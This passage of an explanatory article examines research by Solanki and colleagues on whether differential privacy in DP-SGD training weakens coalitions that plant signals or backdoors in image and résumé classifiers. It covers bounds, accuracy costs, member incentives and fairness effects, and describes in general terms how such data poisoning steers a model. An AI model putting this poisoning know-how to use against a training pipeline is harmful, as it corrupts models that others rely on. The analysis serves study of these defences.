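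At ε = 1, the theorem gives no useful bound even for the 50 images that were enough without DP. To keep kε at 1 for 50 images, the firm would need ε = 0.02, one-fiftieth of the strictest budget in the experiments. The resistance that Solanki and colleagues observed therefore comes from how DP-SGD learns, not from the group guarantee.

Clipping probably accounts for part of it, since even without noise it greatly weakened the similar white-square backdoor that Jagielski and colleagues tested.

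If a batch contains 500 images and the noise multiplier σ is 1, a coalition with 3% of the data can push that batch's summed gradient by up to about 15 clipping lengths. The noise in that direction is only about one clipping length, so it doesn't hide the push.

But ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and DP-SGD adds noise to all of them. The total noise has a length of about 3,300 times the clipping norm, more than six times the largest combined gradient that all 500 images could produce if their gradients pointed in the same direction. Training still works because the useful gradients add up over many steps while the noise largely cancels out, but the model learns more slowly from everyone's data, including the coalition's.

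### A lower bound on the coalition's success

Solanki and colleagues also prove a theorem about how α, the noise and the clipping length affect a coalition's success. It extends a result of Hardt and co-authors for training without DP. Here, the coalition wants a particular set of parameters θ\*, and its success is instead measured by how close the firm's model gets to them.

The coalition is also much more powerful than in the experiments. At every step, its members see the current model and choose new data so that the average gradient moves the model straight towards θ\*. To do this, they have to cancel everyone else's gradients and add a push towards θ\*. If the coalition has 1% of the data, its average gradient must be 99 times as long as everyone else's to cancel it. Clipping limits the coalition's gradients to length C, so the strategy works only where the other contributors' average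 clipped gradient is shorter than about C/99 or already points towards θ\*.

Let D₀ be the model's distance from θ\* at the start and D_T the distance after T steps. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − β,

D_T ≤ (1 − ηr)^T · D₀ + (σC/B) · Γ · Δ,

where

Γ = (1 − (1 − ηr)^T) / r and Δ = √d + √(2 ln(1/β)).

Here η is the step size, B is the smallest batch size and d is the number of parameters. The number r measures how strongly the coalition pulls the model, and it grows with α.

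The first part of the bound is the contraction term. Each step removes a fraction ηr of the remaining distance. If ηr is 0.01, less than 1% of the original distance remains after 500 steps. If the pull is half as strong, so that ηr is 0.005, about 8% remains.

The second part, the noise penalty, is proportional to σ. After many steps Γ is close to 1/r, so doubling the pull halves the penalty. A larger clipping length C lets the coalition pull harder but also increases the noise, so the theorem doesn't determine which clipping length is best for the coalition.

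The penalty is also larger than it needs to be, because the proof adds up the noise from all the steps as if every draw pointed the same way. Independent draws partly cancel, and accounting for this would make the penalty about 14 times smaller in the example with ηr = 0.01. More seriously, the theorem assumes only that the coalition's strategy works at every model on the straight line from the starting point to θ\*. Noise pushes the model off that line, so the proof also needs the strategy to work nearby.

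Even if these points were fixed, the theorem would give only a lower bound on the coalition's success. Adding noise lowers that bound, but this doesn't prove that the coalition will do worse. The model may end up much closer to θ\* than the bound guarantees, and a model some distance from θ\* may still respond to the signal as the coalition intended.

Only an upper bound on a coalition's success, such as the one from group privacy, could prove that the coalition must fail. For coalitions of 1,500 records or more, the group privacy bound does not rule out any level of success, so the experiments are the only evidence that DP-SGD makes these coalitions less effective.

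### What blocking a coalition costs the firm

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't use DP to prevent a large coalition from having significant influence without making its own model uncompetitive. Strict privacy budgets raised the critical mass, but large enough coalitions still succeeded. Blocking those too would require more noise, which would further reduce accuracy.

The table shows the accuracy of models trained without a coalition, using the middle of the three clipping lengths.

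| Dataset | No DP | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank Marketing | 82% | 82% | 80% |

The accuracy lost to differential privacy (DP) varies a lot. On CIFAR-10, a firm that chose ε = 1 would lose almost half its accuracy. Its accuracy would range from 57% with the shortest clipping length to 29% with the longest. On MNIST and Bank Marketing, ε = 1 lowers accuracy by five points or fewer, so a firm could make a coalition's task somewhat harder without losing much accuracy. With short clipping and a loose privacy budget, the Bank Marketing model even did slightly better than without DP, possibly because the noise reduced overfitting.

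The résumé figures may understate the loss. They count ten separate yes-or-no decisions for each résumé, and most résumés probably have only a few of the ten labels, so a model that rarely assigned any label could still score well.

### What taking part costs the members

Stricter privacy means a coalition needs more people, but it lowers the risk to each of them. Solanki and colleagues therefore also analyse how much privacy people lose by taking part and how this affects their incentives to join.

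Invented figures show how these two effects can compete. Suppose a member would lose $1,000 if someone worked out from the model that she took part, and would face a 1% chance of this loss even without her record in the data. Her expected loss without her record is $10. With δ = 0, adding her record can raise it by at most $112, to $122, at ε = 2.5, or by at most $17, to $27, at ε = 1.

If lowering ε from 2.5 to 1 raises the critical mass from 1,000 people to 5,000, the maximum total privacy cost still falls, from about $112,000 to about $86,000. But if recruiting each member costs another $20, the total rises from about $132,000 to about $186,000.

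A calculation like this makes the simplifying assumptions that everyone fears exposure equally, that the worst case DP allows is the expected case, and that the critical mass is known. A real coalition would have to guess how large it needed to be, and some members might face dismissal while others risked nothing.

Solanki and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to join if they believe that DP masks what they do. That belief could be dangerous for workers who fear their employer, because in central DP the firm holds the raw data and can search it for the signal. The guarantee protects members only from people who see the trained model. Fewer members are needed to teach the model a stronger signal, but the firm can also find and filter out that signal more easily.

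An earlier version of the paper raised the possibility that collective action could protect contributors' privacy. On CIFAR-10 without DP, an attack ranked a training image above an unused one in 82% of pairs when there was no coalition, but in only 50%, the same as guessing, when a coalition held 1% of the data. Solanki's thesis instead reports 82% without a coalition and 83% with one. A coalition therefore can't rely on its own signal to hide who contributed.

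Members are also tempted to leave the work to others, because once the model has learned the signal, anyone who uses it benefits, including people who never contributed to the training data. Dorothee Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner studied a similar problem in the #DeclineNow campaign, in which DoorDash couriers agreed to refuse badly paid deliveries. In their model, each courier has reason to join when workers are scarce, but is tempted to leave the effort to others when there are too many workers.

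Differential privacy may make this problem worse. If the firm's privacy curve is Gaussian and ε = 1, no single record can change the chance of success by more than 11 percentage points. In a coalition of thousands, one record would usually have a far smaller effect, so a member who cares only about the result has little reason to take any risk.

### Protection from manipulation or a pretext

Whether a firm should want this resistance depends on who is trying to steer the model. A dishonest group could use the same method to promote a fraudulent product or spoil a competitor's results. Even a coalition with a fair complaint can harm people outside it. If the model assigns a skill to every résumé with a certain tag, employers get worse matches, and applicants who don't know about the tag may lose interviews they deserved. Coalitions may also want opposite things from the same model.

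Solanki describes collective action as a way for users to contest unfair treatment when ordinary channels, such as complaints, fail, and argues that DP shifts power towards the firm. This can happen even when a firm means no harm and adopts DP only to comply with privacy law.

A firm might also use privacy as a pretext. The legal scholar Rory Van Loo warned in 2022 that institutions do this to avoid accountability. Sandy Gould has described how employers can cite privacy duties to refuse workers' representatives workplace data during collective bargaining. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that any firm has adopted DP to weaken collective action, so for now the concern is about firms' incentives.

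The accuracy results make the pretext somewhat less tempting, because DP can't reliably stop a large coalition without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. But a firm may not need to stop one. If workers have to recruit colleagues one by one, raising the critical mass from 1% to 5% of the data could be enough to prevent a campaign from starting.

DP does not distinguish a legitimate coalition from a hostile one, because its definition does not refer to who supplied the records or why. If a union and a fraudster submit the same 500 résumés, the same bound applies to both.

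In practice, a defence that raises the number of records needed to plant a signal may hinder a union more than a fraudster. A fraudster can open fake accounts and apply the signal to every record without error, while a union has to persuade real people, who may join late, make mistakes or drop out. The defence therefore does most to deter groups that need another willing person for each additional record.

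### Small groups also lose accuracy

DP can weaken a group's influence even when its members aren't trying to steer the model. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for groups with little training data than for everyone else. In one example, a model trained with DP-SGD was less accurate on Black faces than on white faces, and the gap was wider than in a model trained without DP.

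Clipping caps a small group's combined influence on the model in the same way whether its members planned to send similar data or simply have similar faces. Records that the model handles badly also tend to have large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most.

A strict group guarantee tightly limits what a model can learn from any k records. This is useful when the records carry a backdoor, but the limit necessarily also applies when they are the only examples of a dialect or a rare disease and the developer wants the model to learn from them.

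In 2022, Bogdan Kulynych and co-authors showed that some subgroups are also more vulnerable than others to attacks that infer who was in the training data. A survey by Ferdinando Fioretto and co-authors that year examined when privacy and fairness conflict and how DP can worsen existing bias. Solanki's experiments didn't measure accuracy separately for different groups of people, so they can't show how often the people who most need to correct a model are also the people DP serves worst.

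Where both problems occur, the private model makes more mistakes about members of a minority, and those members need a larger coalition to correct the mistakes by changing their data.

Training for fairness can make a model easier for a coalition to steer. In their poster, Solanki and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimisation, which tries to reduce the model's error on whichever group it currently serves worst. On Waterbirds, an image dataset, a coalition needed a smaller share of the data than with ordinary training, because the method made the model more sensitive to small groups.
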